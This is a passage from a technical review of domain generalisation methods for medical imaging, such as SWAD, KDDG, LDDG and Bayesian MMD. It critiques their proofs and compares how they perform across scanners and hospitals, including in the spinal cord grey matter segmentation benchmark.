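The alignment step may have little effect. For two hospitals, the corrections to g₁ and g₂ are equal and opposite, so they cancel when the server averages the gradients. If the server instead corrects g₁ first and uses the new g₁ to correct g₂, the average changes slightly. With λ = 0.1, the value Tian and colleagues use, the sum g₁ + g₂ becomes 0.96g₁ + 1.04g₂. With more hospitals, the cancellation is less exact because the server corrects each gradient several times. Tian and colleagues report better scores than plain averaging on skin images and spinal cord scans, but the two-hospital case suggests that alignment may not explain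 the whole difference.

### Weight averaging and distillation: no alignment at all

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) builds its final model by averaging weights from late in training, without adding a loss term or changing the network. At that stage, the weights keep moving around a region where the loss is low. The average includes the weights from every step between the point where the loss on held-out source images stops falling and the point where it has clearly begun to rise.

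The averaged weights tend to lie near the middle of the region where the loss is low, so small changes to them have little effect on the loss. Suppose a model has a single weight, and the loss at the training hospitals is low for any value between 0 and 1. Pooled training might stop at 0.95. If the loss at a new hospital is low only between −0.1 and 0.9, a model with a weight of 0.95 fails there, but one with a weight of 0.5 still works.

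Cha and colleagues support this with a bound on the target error that includes the worst source loss within a set distance of the chosen weights. The bound also includes the average distance between the source and target images, which SWAD does not reduce. It assumes a single labelling rule for all domains and, like the Ben-David bound, is useless when images from the new scanner are perfectly distinguishable from the old ones.

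The evidence from ordinary images favours SWAD over alignment. On five collections of photographs and drawings, average accuracy on unseen domains was 63.3% for pooled training, 63.6% for MLDG, 58.8% for MMD matching and 66.9% for SWAD. Part of SWAD's lead came from longer training on the largest collection. When Cha and colleagues gave pooled training the same number of steps on that collection, its average across the five collections rose to 64.2%. Adding CORAL, an alignment loss, to SWAD raised its average only to 67.3%.

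Distillation trains two networks in turn. In KDDG, the version introduced in *Embracing the Dark Knowledge* (Wang, Chau and colleagues, 2021), a teacher network learns from the usual labels, and a student of the same design then learns from both the labels and the teacher's softened probabilities. For example, halving the teacher's raw outputs before converting them to probabilities softens a prediction of 98% melanoma and 2% mole to 88% and 12%. From these probabilities, the student can learn how much a given melanoma resembles a mole, which it couldn't learn from the label alone. KDDG discards the teacher's probabilities for images the teacher misclassifies.

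KDDG also reduces the influence of images that the student already classifies confidently. With the threshold at 0.8, an image counts fully if the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 or less. It counts a quarter as much at 0.85 and not at all at 0.9 or above. Wang and colleagues argue that an easier learning task leads to better generalisation, and show that replacing more of the source labels with random ones increases the drop in accuracy on an unseen domain. But random labels are wrong as well as harder to learn, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of difficulty.

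### Linear-dependency training

Li and colleagues, who ran the spinal cord tests mentioned earlier, designed linear-dependency domain generalisation (LDDG) specifically for medical images. They observe that medical images vary in fewer ways than everyday photographs, and that many of the variations, such as changes in brightness, are roughly linear transformations. They therefore assume that the features of a melanoma at one hospital are a weighted sum of the features of melanomas at the others.

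To encourage this, LDDG puts the features of a batch of images in a matrix Z, with one row per image. The rank of Z is the number of independent directions needed to build all its rows. With C classes, Li and colleagues want a rank of C, roughly one direction per class. The singular values of Z, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how strongly the rows vary along successive directions, and the rank is at most C exactly when σ with index C + 1 is zero. That singular value is the penalty:

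rank loss = σ_(C+1)

Take two classes, two hospitals and three features:

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, hospital A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Melanoma, hospital B | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Mole, hospital A | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Mole, hospital B | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |

The first two features identify the disease and the third identifies the hospital. The singular values are 1.41, 1.41 and 0.40, so the penalty is 0.40, and reducing it removes information about the hospital. But the penalty does not use the labels. If feature 3 took the values 1 and −1 instead, the singular values would be 2, 1.41 and 1.41. The largest would now belong to the hospital feature, and the penalty would fall on a direction that separates the diseases, which only the classification loss would preserve.

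The rank penalty also allows hospitals to differ along the remaining directions. If melanomas had features (1, 0) at one hospital and (−1, 0) at another, the two vectors would be multiples of each other, so the second would not increase the rank.

LDDG's other addition is a pull towards a fixed distribution. Li and colleagues argue that matching the source hospitals to each other can overfit to those hospitals, so they match all of them to a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A small network turns each image's features into a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every new feature, and the classifier receives a random draw from that distribution. The penalty for each feature is the KL divergence from the standard Gaussian:

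½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

It is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, and 0.5 when μ = 1 and s = 1. The joint objective is

classification loss + λ₁ × σ_(C+1) + λ₂ × KL divergence from the Gaussian

Li and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.001 for both tasks, and λ₂ to 0.4 for skin images and 0.01 for spinal cord scans. The classifier is a single linear layer because their proof requires one.

### What the proof of LDDG establishes

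Li and colleagues present a proof that a small loss at the source hospitals leads to a small expected loss at any related new hospital. The proof assumes that the feature distribution of a target image is a mixture of the distributions of source images with the same diagnosis:

q_T(z) = β₁q₁(z) + β₂q₂(z) + … + β_K q_K(z), with no β below zero

They call it a mild assumption that the target resembles a combination of the sources, since the rank penalty makes features of the same class depend on each other. But the penalty acts only on source images, and a new scanner may shift features in a direction not found in any of them. The method therefore assumes a resemblance that domain generalisation research still has to establish.

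Linear dependence between features does not imply a mixture of distributions either, even at the source. For example, the average of feature values 0 and 2 is 1, but an equal mixture of narrow distributions around 0 and 2 has almost no probability near 1. Linear dependence also allows negative coefficients, which the assumption rules out.

If the assumption does hold, a much shorter argument gives a stronger result. Each distribution has a total probability of 1, so the β must add up to 1. The expected loss on the target image is then a weighted average of the losses on the source images:

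target loss = β₁ε₁ + β₂ε₂ + … + β_K ε_K ≤ ε

where ε is the largest of the source losses. This argument needs no rank penalty, no Gaussian and no linear classifier. The assumption does all the work.

The published proof first shows, correctly, that the target distribution's divergence from the Gaussian is at most the weighted average of the source divergences. Because training minimises the source divergences, the proof then treats the target divergence as zero and replaces the target distribution with the Gaussian. But minimising the divergences does not make them zero. If they were zero for every image, all images would have the same feature distribution, and the classifier could do no better than guess from the class frequencies. The proof also requires the classifier's outputs for the target image to be a weighted sum of its outputs for the source images, with the same weights.

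The final bound is

target loss ≤ Mε + ln C

where M is a limit on the size of the β. Even if the model is perfect at every source hospital, so that ε = 0, the bound is still ln C. For seven classes of skin lesion, ln 7 = 1.95. A model that ignores the image and gives every class a probability of 1/7 has a loss of −ln(1/7), which is also 1.95. The bound therefore cannot certify that LDDG does better than uniform guessing at a new hospital. The method may still work, and on average it scored higher than pooled training in Li and colleagues' own tests, but the case for it rests on those tests.

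### Training on few images

Alignment becomes unreliable when the source hospitals supply few images. Suppose two hospitals have exactly the same distribution of features and each contributes n images. The MMD² formula above, which counts each image's similarity to itself, then gives on average

(2/n) × (1 − κ)

where κ is the average similarity of two different images. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.01 for 100 images per hospital but 0.25 for four. Training would then change the features to remove a difference that exists only by chance. The unbiased version is right on average, but a single small sample can still be far off. Very unequal samples cause trouble too. *Stein Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) cites experiments with samples of 50 and 1,000 in which a test based on MMD wrongly declared identical distributions different in up to 100% of cases.

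In a small batch, the mix of diagnoses can also differ between hospitals. If a batch contains mostly melanomas from one hospital and mostly moles from another, the difference between diseases looks like a difference between hospitals. *Implicit Class-Conditioned Domain Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes this problem for methods that train a second network to recognise the domain. According to *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* (2024), such methods need many samples because the second network has its own parameters to learn. Contrastive alignment needs varied pairs of images, but three images of a rare disease from each of two hospitals give only nine cross-hospital pairs.

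Chen, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalization with Small Data*, represent each image as a distribution of features instead of a single point. They add a Bayesian layer to a pretrained network. Each weight in this layer is a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and spread, rather than a single number. The model draws ten sets of weights for every image, which gives ten versions of the image's features. The versions differ more where the data leave the weights uncertain. The classifier is also Bayesian, and a KL penalty keeps the weight distributions of both layers close to a starting distribution.

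The discrepancy loss, called probabilistic MMD, then works in two stages. The first compares two images by computing D², the MMD² between their ten-point clouds. The second converts this into a similarity between the images,

K = exp(−λD²/2)

and puts K in place of k in the MMD formula for the two hospitals. For a simple case with two draws per image, suppose the draws are −1 and 1 for one image and 0 and 0 for another. Their averages are equal, so a comparison of averages would treat the images as identical. But D² is 0.35, as in the earlier example, and with λ = 1 the similarity K is 0.84 instead of 1. Averaged over all pairs of source hospitals, this discrepancy becomes the global loss.

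Chen and colleagues rewrite the contrastive loss in the same way, using D² between the two images' clouds after a small extra network like the one in MASF:

- ½D² if the images belong to the same class
- ½ max(0, ξ − D²) if they belong to different classes, where ξ is the margin

The total objective is

classification loss + KL penalties on the Bayesian weights + β₁ × contrastive loss + β₂ × probabilistic MMD

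The two alignment losses can conflict when disease prevalence differs between hospitals, because probabilistic MMD matches the hospitals' features overall, while the contrastive loss matches them within each diagnosis. Ten draws from one image add no information about other patients, so the method may smooth the comparison between hospitals but cannot replace missing cases.

The benefit of alignment seems to depend on the task. When Chen and colleagues added the components one at a time for one hospital in the spinal cord data, the Bayesian layers accounted for about four fifths of the gain over an ordinary U-Net. On tissue slides from three institutions, a Bayesian feature layer alone raised average accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.6%, while the full method, with the Bayesian classifier and both alignment losses, reached 84.1%.

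## Controlled experiments that change the scanner and little else

A model may do worse at a new hospital because of the scanner, the patients or local labelling practices. Researchers can isolate the scanner's effect in two main ways. They can sort one collection of images by scanner, train a model on one group and test it on the other, or they can image the same tissue or the same person on several machines.

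### Training on one manufacturer's images and testing on another's

Guo and colleagues split each of seven public datasets into two groups by scanner manufacturer. Four datasets were CT (kidney tumours, lung nodules, head and neck tumours, and HPV infection in throat cancer), two were MRI (prostate tumours and breast cancer stage) and one was chest X-ray (enlarged heart). They trained a classifier on two thirds of the patients in each group, validated it on a sixth and kept the last sixth for testing. They tested every classifier on the test patients from both groups and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

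The AUC was lower on the other manufacturer's images in 11 of 14 comparisons. The average drop was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT.

These figures compare one model on two sets of patients, and one set may simply be harder to diagnose. It is fairer to compare two models on the same test images, one trained on that manufacturer's scans and one on the other's. Rearranging the published AUCs in this way gives the following losses for six of the tasks:

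| Task | Loss on first group's images | Loss on second group's images |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate tumour, MRI | 0.134 (Siemens) | 0.187 (others) |
| Breast cancer stage, MRI | 0.040 (GE) | 0.027 (Siemens) |
| Enlarged heart, X-ray | 0.097 (manufacturer 3) | 0.037 (manufacturer 5) |
| Lung nodule, CT | 0.037 (GE) | 0.043 (others) |
| Head and neck tumour, CT | 0.014 (GE) | 0.019 (others) |
| HPV in throat cancer, CT | 0.011 (GE) | −0.026 (Toshiba) |

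The breast model trained on Siemens scans also did worse on GE scans (0.796) than a model trained on GE scans (0.836). It did slightly better on GE scans than on Siemens scans (0.791) because the GE patients were easier cases.

The high average for MRI in the table comes mostly from the prostate scans. Breast MRI lost about as much as lung CT. Standardised settings are a plausible reason that CT suffers least, but two MRI datasets are too few to establish this. The prostate scans came from three Dutch centres, so a change of manufacturer may also have been a change of hospital.

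Guo and colleagues also replaced up to half of the training images with images from the target manufacturer. This made little difference for CT, and for prostate MRI it helped in only one direction of transfer between manufacturers. It is unclear which direction, because their discussion of this experiment describes Siemens-trained models as transferring well, while their main results show the same models falling to an AUC of 0.505, roughly chance level. Adding random noise to the training images never helped.

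Changing the scanner can reduce performance far more on tasks that depend on fine detail. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested models that detect dividing cells, using slides of 200 breast tumours and four scanners. The F1 score averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from a single different scanner.

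Some MRI models show no measurable loss of performance on a new scanner. *Scanner agnostic large-scale evaluation of MS lesion delineation tool for clinical MRI* describes a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in the brain. The developers trained it on scans from six scanners and tested it on a seventh. Whichever scanner they left out, it did not do significantly worse than a model trained on all seven. Guo and colleagues ran a harder test by training each model on scans from only one manufacturer or one group of manufacturers.

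### Rescanning the same tissue

Rescanning a tissue slide keeps the patient, the staining and the diagnosis the same. The *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset* (2023) contains 44 slides of skin cancer from dogs, each scanned on five machines. *Mind the Gap* (2022), which uses the same slides, explains that annotators outlined the tissue on one machine's images and software transferred the outlines to the other four, so the labels were also the same.

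Segmentation networks tested on images from the scanner they were trained on had a mean Jaccard index of 0.82 to 0.86. On images from other scanners, the index fell by at most 0.08 for a network trained on one scanner and 0.12 for a network trained on another, but the largest drop in the experiment was 0.38. Some of the decline may have been unrelated to optics. One scanner saves time by making everything outside a box around the tissue pure white, and the network trained on its images mislabelled much of the background in images from the other scanners. A developer who noticed this difference could remove it before training.

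A much larger study found almost no scanner effect. Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, trained a model on 20,270 slide images, produced by two scanners, from 4,305 patients with four types of cancer. They then scanned one set of bowel cancer slides on five machines, at least three of which were not used in training. The mean Dice score stayed between 0.829 and 0.846. Two pathologists who outlined the same breast tumours agreed with a Dice score of 0.77. The canine study differs in species, tissue classes and amount of data, so comparing the two studies does not show which difference made Skrede's model more stable.

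A model's average performance can stay the same across scanners while its scores for individual slides change. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* describes a model that screens bowel cancer slides for microsatellite instability, a DNA repair defect. When the same slides were scanned on two scanners, the model's AUC was 0.88 on both, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. The average score difference was only 0.01, but the 95% interval ran from −0.06 to 0.09, so changing the scanner could move a patient near the operating threshold to the other side of it. Two alternative models had lower correlations, 0.82 and 0.70. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of identical slides in which the calibration of large pretrained models changed with the scanner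 even when AUC stayed largely stable.

Local errors affect a whole-slide diagnosis less than a segmentation map, where every one of them remains. *UWarp* (2025) examines a model that predicts whether a breast cancer will disappear after chemotherapy, using 50 slides from five scanners and comparing predictions at 100 matching points on each slide. Predictions for whole slides agreed better between scanners than predictions for the small patches at these points, presumably because some errors cancel when the model combines patches.

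### Sending one person to many scanners

MRI researchers can change the scanner and little else by scanning the same volunteer on many machines. *Automatic segmentation of the thalamus* (Opfer, Krüger and colleagues, 2022) used 477 scans of one healthy man, taken on 123 scanners over about two and a half years. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, shrinks early in multiple sclerosis, so its volume is medically useful.

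They compared three programs. One was their own network, trained on 1,975 scans from 170 scanners. FastSurfer is a public network trained on 160 scans, and FSL is older software without a neural network. On 18 scans with expert outlines, the programs were almost equally accurate, with mean Dice scores of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.87. Their stability was very different:

| Program | Spread on the same scanner | Spread between scanners | Spread between people | Patients flagged |
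|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network | 0.08 mL | 0.28 mL | 0.88 mL | 24% |
| FastSurfer | 0.09 mL | 0.62 mL | 1.09 mL | 16% |
| FSL | 0.15 mL | 0.63 mL | 1.15 mL | 11% |

The spreads are standard deviations. The first two columns of figures are for the travelling man. The third comes from 4,872 patients with no known brain disease and is corrected for age and head size. The last comes from 127 patients with multiple sclerosis.

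With FastSurfer, the spread in measurements of one unchanged man across scanners was 57% of the spread between people. Variance is the square of this spread, so scanner differences of that size would account for about a third of the apparent variance between people (0.57² = 0.32). For the new network, the share would be about a tenth.

Scanner effects make shrinkage harder to detect in individual patients. Opfer and colleagues flagged a thalamus as shrunken only if it was too small even after allowing for the scanner's effect. To be flagged, it had to be about 2.3 mL smaller than expected when measured with the new network, 3.4 mL with FastSurfer and 3.5 mL with FSL.

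A program can flag more patients without detecting tissue loss any better. As Opfer and colleagues point out, a program that returned 15 mL for everybody would be perfectly stable and useless. They take the new network's 24% as evidence that it still detects real differences. But the rule gives a more stable program a more lenient cutoff, which by itself tends to flag more patients, and nobody knew which patients had truly lost tissue. Although the network learned from outlines drawn by FSL, it was more than twice as stable between scanners as FSL. The varied training scans probably helped, but its design also differed from FastSurfer's, and it trained on artificially distorted images.

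The man did not get up between repeat scans on the same machine, so the difference between the first two columns includes the effect of lying down again on another day. That effect seems small. In *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time*, Kondrateva, Barg and Vasiliev (2025) analysed scans of a volunteer taken on one machine on five consecutive days. FastSurfer measured the volunteer's left hippocampus at 4.42 to 4.44 mL on all five days. Across other scanners, the measurements ranged from 4.16 to 4.53 mL.

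Scanner effects of this size matter less for research on large groups. *Lifespan Volume Trajectories From Non–harmonized T1–Weighted MRI* reports that brain volumes differed by 1 to 5% when the same 23 volunteers were scanned on three scanners. Correcting for these differences did not significantly change the relation between age and brain volume in 856 other people scanned at the same sites, because ageing affects measured volume far more than the scanner does.

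Scan settings may matter as well as the scanner. In *Easy-to-use and easy-to-interpret quality control*, Buchert, Suppa and colleagues (2025) ran 18 hippocampus-measuring programs on 446 scans of one man, taken on many scanners, and looked for sessions in which back-to-back scans gave unstable volumes. Two properties, the width of the imaged area and the contrast between grey and white matter relative to the noise, correctly classified 79.5% of the sessions as stable or unstable. A hospital could check both before buying software. However, they predict how well repeat scans on one machine agree, which can be good even when that machine's results differ from those of all the others.

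### Predicting the loss from the images

Repeat scans are expensive, so it would be useful to estimate the loss in performance using ordinary images. Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* with six collections of heart ultrasound images. They trained a U-Net on each of five collections to outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and tested it on all six. The networks scored between 0.89 and 0.93 on their own collection and as low as 0.51 on others. The network trained on CAMUS scored 0.514 on EchoNet-Dynamic, while the one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.789 on CAMUS.

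Framing had a large effect on some scores. An ultrasound image is a fan shape on a black background, and collections crop and stretch it differently. When Elyasi and colleagues blanked out everything outside the fan, cropped the image to it and resized it without distortion, two of the worst scores rose from 0.296 to 0.777 and from 0.243 to 0.631. Some other pairs did not improve.

To predict the remaining loss, they took hundreds of measurements of each image, covering brightness, texture, edges, sharpness and the position of the ventricle, and compared them with the same measurements of the training images. The most useful predictors were how much an image differed from the most similar training images and how far the ventricle was from its usual position. Texture and edges also helped. Brightness and contrast mattered little, since standardising them changed the quality of the predictions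 only slightly.

The predictions explained 61% of the variation in loss (R² = 0.61) for pairs of collections the predictor had not seen, with an average error of 0.08 in the Dice score. The share explained fell to 48% when the predictor had never seen the training collection. It was also 48% for unseen pairs when the predictor used only whole-image measurements, as a hospital with no outlines of its own would realistically have to do.

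The study used many images but only 25 combinations of training and test collection, and CAMUS had a large influence on the results. The predictor underestimated the losses involving CAMUS, the most unusual collection, where a warning would have been most valuable. A simpler analysis measured the distance between collections in the segmentation networks' features. This distance correlated with the Dice score at −0.94 over 15 pairs, but much more weakly without CAMUS.

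The manufacturer was not the main factor here. GE images from CAMUS formed a separate group, while GE images from two other collections mixed with Philips images from the same collections. In one of these collections, networks scored only 0.02 to 0.03 lower when trained on the other manufacturer's images than when trained on images from the same manufacturer as the test set, although the GE test set had just 16 images. The manufacturer may matter more in MRI. *DSMRI* cites a study of travelling volunteers in which the manufacturer was the largest source of differences in grey matter maps, followed by the scanner model.

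### Recognising where an image came from

Elyasi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify which collection an image came from. The best one had a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 17% for guessing. It still reached 95% after they standardised the brightness and removed every measurement of the ventricle and the fan. A neural network can compute similar measurements, so a diagnostic model probably has access to the same information.

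Such information is a temptation when disease is more common at one hospital than at another. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of training images, and 40% of the patients at one and 10% at the other have a disease. A model that recognises the hospital and ignores the disease scores every image from the first hospital higher. Of the diseased patients, 80% come from the first hospital, compared with 40% of the healthy ones. The AUC, counting ties as half, is

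0.8 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.70

Within either hospital, the same model has an AUC of 0.5. Being able to recognise the source does not prove that a model relies on it, although a pneumonia model for chest X-rays did use hospital cues. Elyasi and colleagues trained one network on all five collections, which were easy to tell apart, and it scored within 0.03 of each specialised network on that network's own collection. Aubreville likewise found that a standard measure of how well a classifier can separate two scanners' images did not reflect the loss in detecting dividing cells. This measure is closely related to the distance in the Ben-David bound. The bound limits the target error but need not track it.

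Rescanning the same tissue on another scanner is a more direct check, because any change in the model's score is then caused by the scanner, whatever cue the model was using. A hospital still cannot work out from the size of the change how many more mistakes to expect, because its patients, disease prevalence and labelling conventions may differ too. Suppose a new scanner lowers a model's specificity from 95% to 90% and leaves its sensitivity at 90%. The share of positive results that are correct falls from 95% to 90% if half of the patients are ill, but from 15% to 8% if one in a hundred is.

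## Spinal cord grey matter segmentation with one hospital left out

The grey matter of the spinal cord is a butterfly-shaped core of nerve cells surrounded by white matter, and it shrinks in several diseases. Prados and colleagues cite a study of multiple sclerosis in which the grey matter's cross-sectional area correlated with disability more strongly than did brain volume, the amount of visible damage in the brain and cord, age or disease duration. *Spinal cord gray matter segmentation using deep dilated convolutions* (Perone, Calabrese and Cohen-Adad, 2018) cites similar evidence for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Outlining the grey matter by hand is slow, so researchers want software that can do it on scans from any hospital.

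The grey matter is so small that one voxel can noticeably change a score, as Prados and colleagues warn. Suppose it covers 80 pixels in a slice, and a model misses 20 of them and marks no extra pixels. The Dice score is then 2 × 60/(120 + 20) = 0.86. Because the grey matter is shaped like a butterfly, its outline is long for its area, and those 20 pixels may be fewer than half of its edge pixels.

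### The 2016 challenge

Research groups in London, Montreal, Zurich and Nashville (Vanderbilt University) organised a public competition in 2016. Each group scanned the necks of 20 healthy volunteers. Competitors received 40 scans with expert outlines, ten from each site, and submitted their own outlines for the other 40. The organisers kept the expert outlines for those 40 hidden.

| Site | Scanner | Pixel width | Slice thickness | Contrast | Labelled slices |
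|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Philips Achieva | 0.5 mm | 5 mm | 0.85 | 30 |
| Montreal | Siemens Trio | 0.5 mm | 5 mm | 1.19 | 113 |
| Zurich | Siemens Skyra | 0.25 mm, interpolated from 0.5 | 2.5 mm | 0.66 | 246 |
| Vanderbilt | Philips Achieva | 0.29 mm, interpolated from 0.65 | 5 mm | 0.92 | 122 |

All four sites used gradient-echo sequences, a family of MRI methods that can distinguish grey from white matter, but each used its own version. The London site recorded one echo per pulse, while the others combined several. Zurich also averaged five complete scans of each volunteer. The slice counts come from Chen and colleagues.

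The contrast in the table is the difference in average brightness between white and grey matter, divided by the combined spread of brightness within the two tissues. If both tissues had bell-shaped brightness distributions of equal width and filled the same number of voxels, a rule based on brightness alone would mislabel about 20% of voxels at Montreal and 32% at Zurich. A model therefore has to use shape and position as well, particularly at Zurich.

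Four experts, one from each site, independently outlined all the scans. This is unusual in data from several hospitals, and it means local labelling habits cannot explain much of the difference between sites. The experts had mean Dice scores of 0.89 to 0.93 against the majority vote of all four. The organisers compared the software with each expert separately, which is a harsher test because individuals differ more from one another than from their consensus.

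Six teams submitted results. DEEPSEG, the only deep-learning entry, had the highest mean Dice score, 0.80, but all ten of its performance measures varied significantly between sites (p < 0.001 for each), although its developers could train it on scans from all four. JCSCS, which fits previously outlined cords to each new scan, came second with 0.79. Its Dice score did not vary significantly between sites (p = 0.23), but with only ten test scans per site, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

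Perone and colleagues later raised the Dice score on the hidden test set to 0.85. They also trained on all four sites, after resampling every scan to a pixel width of 0.25 mm. Their network found 95% of the grey matter voxels, but only 77% of the voxels it marked were correct. It therefore marked about 23% more voxels than the experts did (0.95/0.77 = 1.23) and would overstate the grey matter area by about as much. DEEPSEG had a lower Dice score but marked only about 5% fewer voxels than the experts. A doctor measuring the area might prefer DEEPSEG if its error was similar at every hospital.

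### Scores at an unseen hospital

Li and colleagues turned the labelled scans into a leave-one-domain-out test. They trained U-Nets on single slices from three sites, first to locate the cord and then to outline the grey matter inside it. Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used the same two-stage procedure. The table gives the mean Dice score at each site when it supplied no training images:

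| Method | London | Montreal | Zurich | Vanderbilt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.856 | 0.732 | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.743 |
| Contrastive alignment | 0.806 | 0.801 | 0.501 | 0.869 | 0.744 |
| MLDG | 0.859 | 0.801 | 0.527 | 0.884 | 0.768 |
| MASF | 0.850 | 0.812 | 0.529 | 0.894 | 0.771 |
| LDDG | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.554 | 0.891 | 0.788 |
| KDDG (distillation) | 0.875 | 0.823 | 0.568 | 0.889 | 0.789 |
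| SWAD (weight averaging) | 0.873 | 0.838 | 0.539 | 0.890 | 0.785 |
| Chen's small-data method | 0.879 | 0.849 | 0.563 | 0.892 | 0.796 |

More than half of the last method's total gain over pooled training comes from Montreal, where it adds 0.116. It adds 0.059 at Zurich and about 0.02 at each of the other hospitals. But nearly every alternative scored much higher than pooled training at Montreal. Even a probabilistic U-Net, which is designed for ambiguous images and not for aligning hospitals, scored 0.807 there, compared with 0.732 for pooled training. Li and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs for this task, so the low pooled score may partly reflect an unlucky run.

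Weight averaging, which adds no alignment loss, achieves about four fifths of the best method's average gain. Chen and colleagues state that all the methods they compare with use weight averaging, but their scores for MASF, LDDG and KDDG were already published in 2020 and 2021, and the MASF and LDDG scores predate SWAD. The fairest estimate of what the small-data method adds is therefore its lead over weight averaging alone, 0.796 against 0.785.

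The same problem affects the experiment in which Chen and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, with Montreal held out:

| Version | Dice score at Montreal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary U-Net | 0.722 |
| With Bayesian feature layers | 0.793 |
| With a Bayesian classifier as well | 0.827 |
| With alignment of individual pixels added | 0.836 |
| With alignment of whole hospitals added instead | 0.837 |
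| With both kinds of alignment | 0.849 |

The Bayesian parts seem to contribute most, but some of the gain credited to the Bayesian layers may come from weight averaging. Four of the ordinary U-Net's five scores are identical to those of Li's pooled training, which did not use weight averaging, and the fifth, a Dice score of 0.722, is probably a misprint for 0.732. A U-Net with weight averaging scores 0.838 at Montreal, more than the Bayesian version without alignment. The Bayesian versions may also have used weight averaging, as the paper's main experiments did.

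### What the average hides at Zurich

The mean conformity of −209 mentioned earlier came from pooled training at Zurich. A single scan with the mean Dice score would have a conformity of −97, so some scans must have been much worse than average.

Suppose nine out of ten scans had a Dice score of 0.55 and the tenth had 0.11. The mean Dice score would be 0.51. Conformity would be −64 for each of the nine and −1,518 for the tenth, with a mean of −209. Other combinations also fit the published figures, but all of them include some very poor scans. In a scan with a Dice score of 0.11, the model makes 16 errors for every voxel it marks correctly.

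LDDG raised the mean Dice score at Zurich by only 0.05, but it raised conformity to −72, close to the −61 of a single scan with LDDG's mean Dice score. It seems to have improved the worst scans and changed the typical one little. In the example above, raising the tenth scan from 0.11 to 0.55 would raise the mean by 0.04. Improving the worst scans is useful in a clinic, where a grossly wrong outline could do more harm than many slightly inaccurate ones. But a typical Zurich scan still had more wrong voxels than correctly marked ones.

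The distance between outlines shows the same pattern. With pooled training, the average surface distance was 1.87 at Zurich and no more than 0.10 at any other site. Thin errors along the edge could not produce such a difference. In Li and colleagues' examples from Zurich, most methods extend the grey matter far into the white matter.

### Why models fail at Zurich

The Zurich scans might be hard for any model, or only for models trained on scans from other sites. Results from models trained on all four sites can help distinguish these explanations. Perone and colleagues report only an overall score, but it sets a lower limit on the score at Zurich.

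Their Dice scores had a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and a quarter of the test scans came from Zurich. If Zurich's mean was d below the overall mean, the other three sites must have averaged d/3 above it. That difference alone contributes a variance of

¼ × d² + ¾ × (d/3)² = d²/3

The total variance was 0.04², so d is at most 0.04 × √3, or 0.07. The network's mean score at Zurich was therefore at least about 0.78. By the same reasoning, each expert's mean agreement with the experts' majority vote was at least 0.84 at Zurich.

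The Zurich scans are readable, and a network trained on some of them can outline the grey matter in the rest fairly well, so most of the drop to 0.50 seems to be due to domain shift. Some of it may be due to the model, because Perone's network had a different design and training procedure from Li's U-Net.

Low contrast, the most obvious explanation, cannot be the only one, because Montreal has the highest contrast of the four sites but the second-lowest pooled score. Low contrast may still make a model more sensitive to other differences, since it leaves less margin for error.

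*Lost training data* is another possible explanation. Zurich supplied 246 of the 511 labelled slices, so leaving it out removes almost half of them. This matters less than the slice count suggests, because neighbouring slices of one cord are much alike and the remaining scans still come from 30 volunteers, the same number as when any other site is left out. More directly, *vMFNet* (Liu, Thermos and colleagues, 2022) lists results for models trained with all the labels and with a fifth of them. For the three methods that used no unlabelled scans, removing four fifths of the labels lowered the Dice score at Zurich by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. Losing half of the slices is therefore unlikely to explain a drop of 0.28.

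Pixel size may matter more. Li and colleagues cropped every slice to 160 × 160 pixels and mention no resampling to a common pixel size. This crop covers 80 mm at London and Montreal but only 40 mm at Zurich, so a cord of the same size spans twice as many pixels across in a Zurich image. Zurich's pixels are the smallest of any site's, so a model trained without Zurich has to extrapolate. Vanderbilt, whose pixel width lies between those of the other sites, also interpolated its scans and has the highest pooled score, so interpolation itself is not the problem.

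Pixel size could also explain why the score at Montreal is low despite its excellent contrast. When Montreal is left out, the only remaining site with pixels of the same width is London, which supplies 30 of the 398 training slices.

The scanning sequence is the hardest factor to isolate. Only Zurich had thin slices and averaged five scans, and its images also had the most noise relative to the signal. Because no other site scanned this way, the sequence's effects cannot be separated from those of pixel size or contrast.

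Results with BigAug support the idea that appearance and scale are important. BigAug randomly changes the sharpness, noise, brightness, contrast, rotation and scale of the training images. With its default settings, it raised the Dice score at Zurich from 0.504 to 0.547 and conformity from −209 to −76, but lowered the Dice score at London by 0.09. After Li and colleagues tuned the settings, its Dice score at Zurich was 0.556, slightly above LDDG's. Resampling all the scans to one pixel width and repeating the leave-one-out test would test the effect of scale with little extra work, but Li and colleagues do not report doing this.

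### Mixing image styles and exchanging labels

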